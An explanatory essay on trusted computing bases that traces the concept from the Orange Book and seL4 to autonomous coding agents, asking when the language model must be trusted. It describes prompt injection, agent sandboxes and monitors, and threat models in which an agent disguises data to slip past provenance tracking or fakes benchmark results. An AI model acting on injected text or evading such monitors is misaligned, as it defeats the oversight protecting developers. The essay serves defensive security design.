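# The trusted computing base of an autonomous coding agent

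## What is a trusted computing base, and what are the parts of a coding agent?

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of hardware, software, data and people that must work correctly for a system's security policy to hold. The term came out of American military computing around 1980, when the armed services wanted users with different clearances to share one machine. An autonomous coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on a developer's computer, sometimes taking dozens of steps without human input. Such an agent handles source code, passwords and network connections, so a failure in some of its parts can leak a secret or put malicious code into a product. Defining the agent's TCB means determining which parts these are and whether the model has to be one of them.

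The standard definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), a grading scheme for secure computers that most people call the Orange Book. It defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", meaning the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. The Orange Book also requires designers to build the TCB so that protection does not depend on anything outside its boundary. Even if a game on such a system contained hostile code, it could not read files that its player had no clearance to read.

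"Trusted" here means that security depends on a component, whereas in ordinary speech it is praise. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, adopts the US National Security Agency's usage, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. The chapter's example is an agency employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat. He was trusted, because the agency's secrets depended on him, but he was not trustworthy. A part's place in the TCB is therefore no evidence of its quality. A team can also trust a download server in this sense without ever having thought about it.

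### Policy and boundary

A TCB can be identified only after somebody states the security policy it must enforce. The Orange Book's glossary defines a policy broadly, as the laws, rules and practices by which an organisation manages, protects and distributes sensitive information. Ross Anderson's chapter calls for a more succinct statement, such as a bank's rule that two managers must authorise any transaction over $1,000,000. For a coding agent, a policy might allow changes only to files inside the workspace (the project directory in which the agent may read and write) and prohibit any password or access key from leaving the machine. A different policy may well put different components in the TCB.

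A security boundary is a line at which a system enforces such a policy. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* (revised May 2026) describes it as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The classic example is the line between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries, anyway?* repeats Mark Russinovich's description of a security boundary as a wall that code and data can't pass unless a security policy authorises them to.

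Microsoft's list of security boundaries leaves out User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for an administrator's consent before a system-wide change. Microsoft classifies it as "defense-in-depth" and does not by default issue security updates for ways around it. The list also includes no boundary between an administrator and the Windows kernel, because administrators can already switch off security features and uninstall updates. Microsoft counts administrators as part of the Windows TCB.

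That puts people inside the TCB, which the Orange Book only partly did. Its glossary says enforcement depends solely on the mechanisms within the TCB and on administrative staff correctly entering settings such as a user's clearance. A mistyped setting can defeat even a perfect mechanism, so it seems more accurate to include the staff and their settings in the TCB. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running AI agents, includes the human operator who accepts an approval request.

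### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out a US Air Force advisory panel's answer to how a system can enforce a policy against a program already running inside it. Until then, military sites had mostly kept outsiders away from the computer and cleared everyone inside for its most secret data. The Air Force wanted to give up this uniform clearance, partly to save money. The panel thought its plan might cut the cost of running systems with classified data by 20 to 40 percent. But without uniform clearance, the system had to be protected against legitimate users, who could write and run any program they liked. The owner of a coding agent faces a comparable problem, because an authorized process issues commands that nobody has read in advance.

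The panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a subject (a user or a running program) reaches for an object (a file, a device, another program), the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that subject may do. One can write the list as a table with subjects down the side, objects along the top and the permitted operations in the cells. A mechanism that implements this idea has to meet three requirements:

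- It must be tamper-proof. If the programs under control can alter the check, there is no check.
- It must always be invoked, a requirement that later writers call complete mediation. Where designers suspend the check for some group of programs, Anderson reasons, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to full analysis.
- It must be verifiable, which for the panel meant small enough for analysis and tests of assured completeness. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

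Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the Honeywell HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a monitor of sorts. For input and output, however, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Nor was the system tamperproof, since several teams had already broken in. The case shows how a TCB grows without anyone deciding to enlarge it, because the policy comes to depend on code that escapes the check.

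The monitor is the central part of a TCB but seldom all of it. Anderson listed what the monitor concept does not cover: identifying users, physically protecting the machine, securing its communication lines and ensuring that the hardware works. If the login program admits the wrong person, even a flawless monitor will give that person someone else's rights. The TCB therefore includes the monitor and everything that must work correctly for the monitor to be effective.

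The Orange Book also extended the term to systems without a compact monitor, where the TCB may be the entire operating system. According to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), systems must meet all three of Anderson's requirements only from class B3 upward, near the top of the Orange Book's scale. *Computers at Risk* also criticises the Orange Book for focusing too much on the disclosure of secrets, with little on the integrity of information and almost nothing on networks. Those gaps matter for a coding agent because its ordinary job is to alter files and its model is usually reached over a network.

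*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) still presents the three requirements as the design rules for a monitor, and *Kairos* (2026), a system for confining AI agents, uses them for its own monitor.

### One task through a coding agent

An agent, in the formula that Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, use for the eleven systems whose source code they studied, is a model plus a harness. The harness is everything except the model: the program that builds the model's input, carries out its requests, manages permissions and keeps the record of the session. Its size varies enormously. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, manages with about 100 lines of code, a single tool and, by way of safety, a limit on cost and on the number of steps. Commercial harnesses run up to a million lines, and OpenAI's Codex has policy rules, a model that reviews approvals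 and operating-system sandboxes for three platforms. (A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, processes and network addresses that a program can reach.)

When a developer types "fix the failing tests", an example from *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation of its coding agent, the model receives more than that sentence. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what OpenAI's harness puts before the developer's sentence: general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox, the user's standing instructions and a note on the current directory. In Claude Code, the standing instructions are in a rule file called CLAUDE.md, or in AGENTS.md if the project has one for other agents, and the harness loads them in every session. It also loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that the model saved during earlier work,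 and short descriptions of any installed skills. A skill is a bundle of instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task. The harness loads the skill's full text only when the agent uses it.

The model then produces text, which is either a final message to the developer or a request for a tool call, such as running the test suite. The request itself changes nothing on the machine. A permission check may follow before the call is executed, and its form depends on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves each file edit and shell command. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode.

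If the call goes ahead, the tool runner executes it. The runner may be part of the harness or a separate MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to the agent through the Model Context Protocol. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. *Agent libOS* notes that an MCP server the harness starts as a local program runs as native code under the user's account.

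The call returns its result as text, here a list of test failures. The harness appends this text to everything the model has already received and queries the model again. In Anthropic's example, the agent then reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Each round makes the input longer, and when the input approaches the model's limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a condensed version. Claude Code also writes every message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the developer's disk, and a later session can resume from that file.

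The agent can run any command that the developer could run at the terminal. If the tests fail because a library is missing, it may use a package manager to install the library by name. The package manager downloads it from a package registry, a service where developers get software that other people wrote. The library's code then runs the next time the tests run.

The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call, but the changed files remain. Bolin remarks that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, rather than the closing message. The developer's editor later opens those files, and the build system reads them to compile and test the project, perhaps on another computer. Both programs usually run outside any sandbox that held the agent's commands. Claude Code can restore earlier versions of files the agent edited, but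 it can't undo an action on a remote database or a deployment.

### Prompt injection

The developer in this example wrote one sentence of the model's input. The rest came from project files, error messages, rule files and tool results, and the model received all of it as a single sequence. This allows prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence in his CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve him. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed with queries that keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David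 C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed, and advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that an outsider can manipulate into acting for him.

Harnesses mark their inputs. Codex gives every item a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. System text ranks above the developer's configuration, which ranks above the user's messages. But the model has learned to follow this ranking only more or less reliably, so it is not a boundary in Microsoft's sense. Anyone who can write to a file, web page or package description that the agent will read therefore has some chance of influencing its next tool call, so the origin of each input matters for security.

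Designers disagree about whether the model itself belongs in the TCB. *APPA* (2026), which tracks where an agent's data came from, leaves the model out because injected text may lead it to propose any tool call. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, includes the model's weights but warns operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) objects that a model, as a trusted part, lacks the predictable behaviour of the hardware and kernels that traditionally filled that role.

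## Why should a trusted computing base be small?

Anderson's panel wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely, and later designers extended that preference to the whole TCB. Steinberg's *Minimize your TCB using a Microkernel-Based System* quotes the computer scientist Butler Lampson's definition of the TCB as a small amount of hardware and software, distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. Designers usually give three reasons for keeping the TCB small: less code contains fewer flaws, people can review or prove correct only a limited amount of it, and each privileged part gives an attacker another way in.

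### Fewer lines, fewer flaws

A smaller TCB is likely to contain fewer bugs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. Li, Koh and Nieh (2019), in *Protecting Cloud Virtual Machines from Commodity Hypervisor and Host Operating System Exploits*, counted the trusted code in several hypervisors, which are programs that run virtual machines (simulated computers that let several customers share one physical machine). KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, had a TCB of 1,857,575 lines, while HypSec, their own redesign of KVM, had one of 8,566. By Heiser's rule of thumb, KVM's TCB would contain roughly 1,860 to 5,570 bugs and HypSec's about 9 to 26.

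This assumes that bugs are equally dense everywhere, which is doubtful. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the research group behind the small operating-system kernel seL4, lists 160 bugs in that kernel's 8,700 lines of C. Testing and student projects found 16 of them, or just under two per 1,000 lines, which fits the rule of thumb. The group found the other 144 only when it tried to prove the code correct. The true density was therefore at least 18 per 1,000 lines, although seL4 was new at the time and mature code may have fewer bugs.

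Bug density may also vary with how a program is divided. *Improving Xen Security through Disaggregation* (Murray, Milos and Hand, 2008) cites an older study by Basili and Perricone in which larger modules had lower error rates, possibly because mistakes tend to occur at the interfaces between modules. Many bugs also don't affect security. A 200-fold difference in size, like the one between KVM and HypSec, probably outweighs all of these factors, but a twofold difference may not.

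### What a proof costs

seL4 is the standard example for the argument from review. It is a microkernel, which means that only a minimum of code runs with full control of the hardware, while file systems, network code and device drivers run as ordinary processes. It has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. Its developers wrote a formal specification of the kernel's behaviour and proved, with a computer checking the proof, that the C code implements it. They also proved that a system with this specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability.

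According to Heiser, the first of these proofs took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, not counting work on reusable tools. That is more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. Trustworthy Systems puts the whole project, including design and programming, at about 25 person-years, and estimates that a second attempt would take fewer than ten.

The effort also grows with the square of the specification's size. If that relationship held at larger sizes, a specification ten times as large would need a hundred times the work, or about 1,100 person-years. Splitting a system into equal modules and verifying each separately could in theory reduce the total, but Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic. The functions of a minimal kernel also depend on each other too much to split easily.

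In return, the proof rules out whole classes of failure, such as stack overflows and kernel crashes. It assumes that the hardware, the boot code and a small amount of assembly code work correctly, and it does not cover multicore machines or leaks through timing. A confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was still missing when Heiser wrote in March 2026, but the seL4 project has since announced that it is finished. No proof can show that the specification has every property its users expect, because their expectations are informal.

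Heiser writes that verification removes the kernel from the TCB, because nobody has to trust what has been proved mathematically. But in the NSA's terms, the kernel is still trusted, and the proof is a good reason to call it trustworthy too.

The review argument depends on how hard proofs are to produce, and AI is making them easier. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) reported that a small language model had proved 51.67 percent of 660 seL4 theorems, against 27.06 percent in earlier work. Models have improved considerably since. A speaker at the seL4 Summit (2026) wrote that AI is "rapidly lowering the barrier to entry". Developers may soon be able to verify much larger systems than seL4. But somebody still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes the right behaviour, which is easier when the system is small.

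### Fewer ways in

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the classic argument for small protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of least privilege gives every program and user only the rights that the job requires, and their principle of economy of mechanism keeps the design as simple and small as possible. They reasoned that ordinary use doesn't reveal unwanted paths to protected data, because ordinary users don't try them. Finding them requires inspecting the code line by line, which works only on a small design.

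Systems built on the Xen hypervisor depart from these principles. The hypervisor is fairly compact, but it relies on a control virtual machine called Dom0, a complete Linux system with device drivers, administrative tools and nearly as much privilege as the hypervisor. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, by Colp, Nanavati and colleagues, lists 23 reported flaws in Xen that an attacker could exploit from a customer's virtual machine. Two were in the hypervisor and 21 were in Dom0's services, including 14 in the code that imitates hardware devices. Because these services all shared one domain of trust, compromising any one of them endangered every customer on the machine.

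Colp and colleagues consider size less important than this sharing of privilege, and doubt that a line count is a good measure of a system's security. Least privilege can limit the damage without removing any code. In seL4, a process can reach an object only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and the permitted operations. Mainstream systems mostly check a user's identity against a list, so a program usually has all the rights of the user who started it, as a coding agent does when it runs commands on the developer's account. Heiser argues that capabilities protect a service from becoming a confused deputy, because the service has no general authority that an outsider could exploit. Capabilities can't prevent a program from misusing the rights it holds.

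### Separating domains

One way to shrink a TCB is to limit what the kernel does. John Rushby proposed the separation kernel in 1981, after developers had struggled to build and verify large security kernels for general-purpose shared computers. A separation kernel divides one machine into domains. To the programs inside it, each domain should be indistinguishable from a separate computer, connected to the others only by known communication lines. Verifying the kernel means proving that no other channels exist between domains. The kernel doesn't have to apply rules about clearances or documents, because a separate component on the line between two domains can do that.

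Heiser describes such a layout on seL4. Several untrusted components each have a channel to one trusted component, for example a firewall, and no channels to each other. All their communication must pass through the firewall, so the layout itself provides complete mediation, and the untrusted components can be any size. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, can run unmodified Linux drivers in their own virtual machines, where a faulty driver cannot compromise the rest of the system. Heiser still advises against using Linux drivers for safety-critical devices, because anyone who needs the device then depends on a large body of Linux code.

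A small kernel can also get the separation wrong. microkerneldude's *Security Fiasco* (2014), a post on Heiser's blog, discusses Fiasco.OC, a microkernel of about 20,000 to 35,000 lines that some people had promoted as a base for national security systems. Its designers gave each partition its own pool of memory, but researchers at TU Berlin found that a shared management structure undermined the isolation between the pools. Heiser, who leads work on a competing kernel, criticised the researchers' threat model but still considered it a serious failure that one partition could deny service to another. He thought Fiasco.OC would need a comprehensive redesign.

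Even a sound separation kernel secures only part of a system. The NSA published security requirements for such kernels in 2007 and withdrew them in 2011, on the grounds that meeting them did not give enough confidence in the larger system around the kernel.

### Splitting a privileged part

Developers can split an existing large privileged component into smaller parts. Murray and colleagues did this with Xen, starting with a list of the code that could read or alter a customer's virtual machine. The list included the hypervisor, Dom0's Linux kernel and the domain builder, a program that loads a new virtual machine into memory and starts it. The builder accessed the new machine's memory through a driver that was open to every process with administrator rights in Dom0, so all of those processes belonged to the TCB too. The TCB therefore had no fixed size, because an administrator could enlarge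 it by starting another program.

Murray and colleagues moved the builder into its own small virtual machine and removed the driver's privileged functions. This added about 9,700 lines to the TCB and removed about 1.1 million, mostly a standard C library and the Python interpreter. Customers also no longer had to trust the administrator's programs in Dom0 with their machines' memory. However, Dom0's kernel stayed in the TCB, with 1.5 million lines of C and up to 2.4 million more in drivers, because it controlled devices that could read and write any part of physical memory. By these figures, the TCB shrank by only about 20 to 40 percent, depending on how many drivers are counted. Murray and colleagues expected that hardware limits on the devices' memory access would later allow the kernel to be removed too.

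They also had to decide how much of the builder to trust, and they chose the largest of three options. The smallest would have trusted only two operations, one that maps another machine's memory and one that sets its processor registers. Both are so flexible that checking requests for them would have taken code almost as complex as the builder code left outside the trusted base. The largest option put the whole building procedure inside the trusted base and exposed a single function with very little input to check.

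Murray and colleagues reasoned that a mistake in the code that checks untrusted input is especially likely to let an attacker in, so extra trusted lines are worth having if they simplify that code. They also preferred operations that finish in one step, because the number of cases to test rises steeply when callers have to make several calls in the right order. A line count doesn't measure how simple the checking code is or how many cases need testing.

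Colp and colleagues went further in 2011 with Xoar, a version of Xen that divides the control machine into nine classes of service machine, each with one task and only the privileges that task needs. The service machines that start the computer and set up its hardware shut down before any customer's machine runs. By their count, the trusted code on top of the hypervisor fell from Linux's 7.6 million lines to the new builder's 13,500. The hypervisor's own 280,000 lines still had to be trusted. Xoar confined the damage from 21 of the 23 flaws, all but the two in the hypervisor.

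The division slowed the system only slightly. Disk throughput hardly changed, and network throughput fell by 1 to 2.5 percent. Xoar can also restart its services regularly from a clean state, so that an intruder cannot stay for long, but this slows the system more. Restarting the network service every ten seconds reduced throughput by 8 percent, and restarting it every second reduced throughput by 58 percent.

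### Outside the kernel but inside the TCB

Xoar's figure of 13,500 lines leaves out the network service. An attacker who took over that service could not read arbitrary memory in other virtual machines, but could intercept the traffic of every customer machine that used it. The service is therefore outside the TCB for a policy of protecting the machines' memory, but inside it for a policy of keeping unencrypted traffic secret, even though it has its own virtual machine. Moving a function out of a privileged component removes it from the TCB only when the policy no longer depends on that function.

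In a reply to a reader of his blog, microkerneldude, Heiser accepted the same point about microkernels: a networked program depends on its network driver wherever the driver runs.

Published sizes for the same product can differ greatly depending on what is counted. Li and colleagues give 71,604 lines for Xen without Dom0 and 2,054,756 with it. Dom0 belongs in the count because it can get a copy of a virtual machine's entire state, including its encryption keys, from the hypervisor. The smaller figure applies only if the operator has disabled such features.

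### Untrusted components behind a trusted wrapper

Hohmuth, Peter and colleagues (2004) argued in *Reducing TCB size by using untrusted components* that many secure applications can safely use untrusted components through a small trusted wrapper. They thought the hypervisors of the time made this difficult because most had no built-in way for components to exchange messages. Murray and colleagues later added one to Xen. Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues (2006) built on the same idea in *The Nizza secure-system architecture*. In Nizza, small security-critical applications run on a small kernel next to a complete conventional operating system, whose services they can use without trusting it.

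The simplest case is a program that saves a secret file to a file system it does not trust. The wrapper encrypts the file with a key that the file system never receives, and adds a cryptographic check value. The file system stores the result like any other file. When the program reads the file back, the wrapper verifies the check value, rejects the file if it has changed, and otherwise decrypts it. TU Dresden's lecture slides *Security Architectures* describe such an operating system as "trusted to store data, but not to see it".

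The file system and the disk driver are now outside the TCB for a policy against disclosure and undetected changes. That TCB includes the wrapper, its key and the encryption code. A hostile file system can still delete or withhold the file, so it remains in the TCB for any policy that requires the data to be available. It can also return an older version with a valid check value, unless the wrapper keeps its own record of the latest version.

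HypSec treats almost an entire operating system this way. A small trusted core controls the memory and processor state of the virtual machines. An untrusted Linux host does most of the remaining work, such as driving the devices, allocating memory and scheduling the virtual machines. Linux's scheduling code alone has more than 20,000 lines, and none of it needs access to customers' data. The host also loads each virtual machine's starting image from disk, but the core checks the image's digital signature before running it. The virtual machines encrypt whatever they send to the disk or the network.

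Li and colleagues examined 30 known flaws in Linux and KVM and judged that HypSec would protect the virtual machines' data against 25 of them. Four of the other five allowed denial of service, which HypSec does not try to prevent, and one let users gain extra rights inside their own virtual machine. HypSec often slowed real workloads by less than 10 percent.

A wrapper can also check an untrusted component's work instead of hiding data from it. The seL4 developers compile their kernel with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and, in Heiser's view, probably contains bugs. They don't need to trust GCC, because a separate set of tools proves that the finished binary behaves as the verified C code should. GCC sees all of the source code, but if it made a mistake, this proof would fail. The checking tools replace GCC in the TCB.

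Checking and encryption both have limits. Checking is worthwhile only if it is simpler than doing the work. Murray and colleagues kept one step of the domain builder inside the TCB, although it used no privileged operation, because validating its result would have been nearly the same job as producing it. Encryption suits components that store or carry data, but not those that have to work with its contents. A language model has to read source code to repair it, so a wrapper around a coding agent's model can't simply encrypt the code. It has to restrict or check the model's output.

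## Does the answer depend on the security policy?

A wrapper that restricts or checks a model's output can move the model out of the TCB for some policies but not for others. Butler Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* uses an office network to show how the TCB depends on the policy. Suppose the policy says only that the office's machines may use the Web and no other internet service, and that nobody outside may connect to them. The TCB is then just the firewall, including its settings. If the policy also forbids running software downloaded from the internet, the browser and the settings that disable such downloads join the TCB, because a firewall that lets web traffic through can't enforce that rule.

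Lampson's other example is a Unix computer whose users may read the system directories and may read and write their own home directories. Here the TCB is roughly the hardware, the kernel and every program that can write to a system directory, whatever the program is for.

At least one official definition makes the policy explicit. ATIS's glossary entry for *TCB subset*, taken from the US government's draft Federal Criteria of 1992, describes a mechanism that controls a set of subjects' access to a set of objects "on the basis of a stated access mediation policy P". The entry then lists Anderson's three requirements, all of which concern the access that P covers.

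### A test for membership

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) also uses Lampson's definition, under which anything outside the TCB can safely misbehave. A part is therefore inside the TCB if it could break the policy by behaving as badly as its access allows while the other parts work correctly. Its access includes everything it can reach directly and everything it can get other parts to do. The cause of the misbehaviour, whether a bug, an attacker or bad training, makes no difference.

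Testing the parts one at a time can miss harm that takes several parts acting together. Under the bank's two-manager rule, two dishonest managers can empty an account, though neither could alone. The parts left outside the trusted computing base must therefore also pass the test together. *Kairos* does this by treating an agent's model, tools, memory and processes as a single unit that may be fully hostile.

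Lampson and colleagues say that a part outside the TCB may cause the system to refuse access it should have granted, but must never cause it to grant access it should have refused. They call such a system "fail-secure". By this standard, an agent that ignores its task or ruins its own work is a nuisance but has not broken an access policy. If the policy required a finished repair, however, the model could break it by doing nothing.

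An experiment in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) comes close to the membership test. The paper describes a layer outside the model that authorises an agent's actions. To measure this layer independently of the model's own resistance to attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the layer reduced the success rate of attempts to send data out from 75–100 percent, depending on the domain, to zero. It also stopped all 544 data-stealing cases in a second benchmark, InjecAgent.

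Other kinds of harm were harder to stop. A further check, which compares each request with the task declared at the start, cut destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 percent and manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 percent. Under the membership test, the model is still inside the TCB for a policy that forbids manipulation, because a compromised model can sometimes break that policy. The results suggest that the model is outside the TCB for a policy against data theft, although a benchmark cannot rule out attacks it does not contain.

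### One agent, three policies

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent's commands and file edits run in a container, an isolated environment that has its own view of files and network connections but shares the host computer's kernel. The only host directory visible in the container is the workspace. A deployment key, a secret that lets its holder publish new versions of the product, is stored elsewhere on the host. When the test passes, the team merges the agent's changes into the product's code.

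The team might want any of three policies to hold:

1. No file outside the workspace changes.
2. The deployment key does not leave the machine.
3. The merged code does only what the developer asked for.

Under the first policy, the container is inside the TCB because the software that sets it up can write anywhere on the host, and a mistake in the container's settings could let the agent do the same. The model is outside the TCB because, at worst, it can generate a command that deletes every file in the workspace. The developer may lose a day's work, but the policy allows changes in the workspace.

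The container is also in the TCB for the second policy, since it keeps the key out of the agent's reach. The model is outside the TCB as long as neither it nor its commands can read the key. But the developer may later want the agent to deploy the repaired product too, and may copy the key into the container for that purpose. That would bring the model into the TCB, because a model with network access could then send the key anywhere, even though the container still works as configured. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the key leaves the machine as soon as the harness includes it in the model's input.

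*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* has a similar example, in which a coding agent needs an access key to upload a container image. Because the agent has a legitimate use for the key, a yes-or-no check on access isn't enough. The policy has to allow the key to be sent only to the upload address, and something other than the model has to enforce this if the model is to stay outside the trusted computing base.

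For the third policy, the container is inside the TCB because it has write access to the workspace and could alter the code after the model wrote it. Even a perfect container would let the model write a change that makes the test pass and also does something the developer never asked for, because writing to the workspace is the agent's job. The model is therefore also inside the TCB unless something checks the code before the team merges it. That check would then be inside instead, much as the proof tools replaced the compiler in seL4's TCB.

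Lampson divides security needs into secrecy, integrity, availability and accountability. The first and third policies are both about integrity, yet the model is in the TCB under only one of them. "Integrity" is therefore too broad a category to settle what belongs in the TCB. The policy has to specify what must stay intact, which is the rest of the disk in one case and the meaning of the code in the other.

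### What the published lists contain

Agent security researchers often list the parts they consider trusted, and their lists appear to contradict each other. The survey *SoK* includes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour) in its list, but calls the model an "untrusted code generator" in the same section. *Systems Security Foundations*, from December 2025, calls the model a central part of the TCB in many AI systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by some of the same researchers, treats the model as untrusted. Kairos and *Agent libOS* also leave the model out, but they differ on what to include.

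| Source | What has to hold | On the trusted list | The agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK* | Data, credentials and infrastructure stay safe, and the agent follows its intended goals | Weights and system prompt, sandboxes and validators, secret storage, index of private documents | Weights inside, output untrusted |
| *Systems Security Foundations* | No single policy, since it surveys many agents | Mainly the model | Inside |
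| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | No prohibited action or flow of information | Host operating system, sandbox, policy, reference monitor | Outside |
| *Kairos*, for confinement | Nothing leaves the isolated environment until the monitor releases it | Isolation layer, monitor, host | Outside |
| *Agent libOS* | No operation or data flow through the runtime without authority | Runtime, approving human, Python interpreter, storage, host operating system and others | Outside |

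Some of these differences come from the policy, some from assumptions about the attacker, and some from the word "trusted".

### Differences in policy

The effect of the policy is clearest in systems with unusual goals. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system meant to keep a reliable record of what an agent did. Its TCB is a small kernel that includes the event log, while the agent, its tools and the network are outside. The agent could wreck a whole project without breaking this policy, as long as the log records it. The paper's list of TCB components leaves out the hardware, but the design also assumes that the processor and storage work correctly, so by the membership test they are inside as well.

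In *BenchShield* (2026), the policy is that an agent under evaluation can't fake its results. The trusted computing base includes the evaluation host, the operating system, the container software and BenchShield's own validators and recorders. The agent, its workspace and most of the code that comes with the task are outside it. The procedure that scores the result is trusted only within its own boundary. BenchShield does not try to show that this procedure perfectly captures what people want. A team would need to show roughly that for the third policy.

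*PerMIT* (2026) protects the integrity of an agent's stored memory. It treats typed commands as the user's own wishes, but pasted text may come from someone else, so its TCB has to include a channel that distinguishes typed text from pasted text and tool output. None of the lists in the table includes such a channel.

Agent libOS includes the human in its TCB for a similar reason. Its policy allows some actions only if a person approves them, so a careless approval can defeat the policy. Yet Agent libOS also assumes that an attacker may control the free-text answers that people give the agent, so the same person is inside the TCB when approving an action and outside it when answering a question. Kairos doesn't name any people in its TCB, but it does assume that the user who sets the task and the operator who writes the policy are beyond the attacker's reach. A careless operator could still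 write a policy that lets the monitor release the wrong things, so Kairos also relies on the operator, even though its list doesn't include one.

*AgentKernel* (2026) uses two language-model classifiers as guards. One checks the content that reaches the agent, and the other checks the actions the agent requests. Both are inside the TCB because their decisions enforce the policy. *AgentKernel* describes the TCB as large and not yet minimised, and asks whether fixed rules could replace the classifier that checks actions. Keeping the model that does the work outside the TCB helps little if another model with similar weaknesses has to approve that work.

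The designs that exclude the working model from the trusted computing base have policies about actions and information flows, and none guarantees that the agent's work will be right. Muruaga calls this limit the "alignment boundary". The system restricts which powers an agent can use and in what combinations, but it can't determine whether a permitted action is the right one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise excludes hallucination and deceptive behaviour within models from its scope. These designs support leaving the model outside the trusted computing base for the first two policies in the example, but provide no evidence that it can stay outside for the third.

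The policy a system enforces can also differ from the one its owner had in mind. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three trusted parts: the code that intercepts actions, the machinery that tracks where data came from, and the reference monitor. It also assumes that the written policy faithfully represents what the user wants. If the policy permits an unsafe action, the paper's guarantee does not apply, even if the monitor enforces the policy correctly.

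Lampson remarks that one man's policy is another man's mechanism. A company may want only authorised employees to see confidential information, but a computer can't enforce this until somebody lists which information is confidential and which employees are authorised. If the policy is what the company wants, those lists are part of the TCB, because an error in them exposes a document just as a bug in the monitor would. A policy that a coding agent may do "only what the developer asked for" is much harder to turn into such a list.

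### Differences in the threat model

A threat model states what an attacker controls and how the other parts may behave. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) assumes that an agent is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it doesn't intentionally act against its user but prompt injection may mislead it. The membership test makes a stronger assumption, that a part behaves as badly as its access allows. A defence can therefore succeed under the weaker assumption and still leave the model inside the TCB.

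Kairos uses both kinds of assumption. It guarantees confinement, meaning that nothing leaves the isolated environment unless the monitor releases it, even if the agent is fully hostile. Its second goal is authorisation, meaning that the monitor releases only what it should. For this, the monitor relies partly on tracking where a value came from, which fails if the agent deliberately disguises the value. Kairos therefore assumes that the agent may follow injected instructions completely but will not disguise data to hide its origin. By the membership test, the model is outside the TCB for confinement and inside it for authorisation. Kairos does not guarantee authorisation but tests it by experiment.

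If the model runs on someone else's servers, its provider is inside the TCB for a secrecy policy, because a dishonest provider could pass on everything the model reads. This holds even though the model's output is not trusted at all. Kairos treats the connection to the provider as internal so that agents can use such models, and assumes that the provider doesn't collude with the attacker. Running the model within the isolated environment removes the need for this assumption.

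The user may be the attacker. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) considers a company in which an operator sets the rules and an employee gives the agent its tasks. The operator's rules can restrict what the employee makes the agent do, and the operator can reject the employee's approvals as a source of authority. On a personal computer, one person has both roles, so this protection disappears. The same software with the same rules can therefore have the user in its TCB at home but not in an office.

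Zhang and colleagues include AGATE's decision logic, rules and records in its TCB, along with the parts of the host's harness that intercept tool calls, deliver genuine approvals and protect the rules from changes. They warn that leaving the rest of the harness off the list does not remove these dependencies. *Right to History* similarly omits the hardware from its list, and Kairos omits the provider, although both papers state the dependency elsewhere as an assumption.

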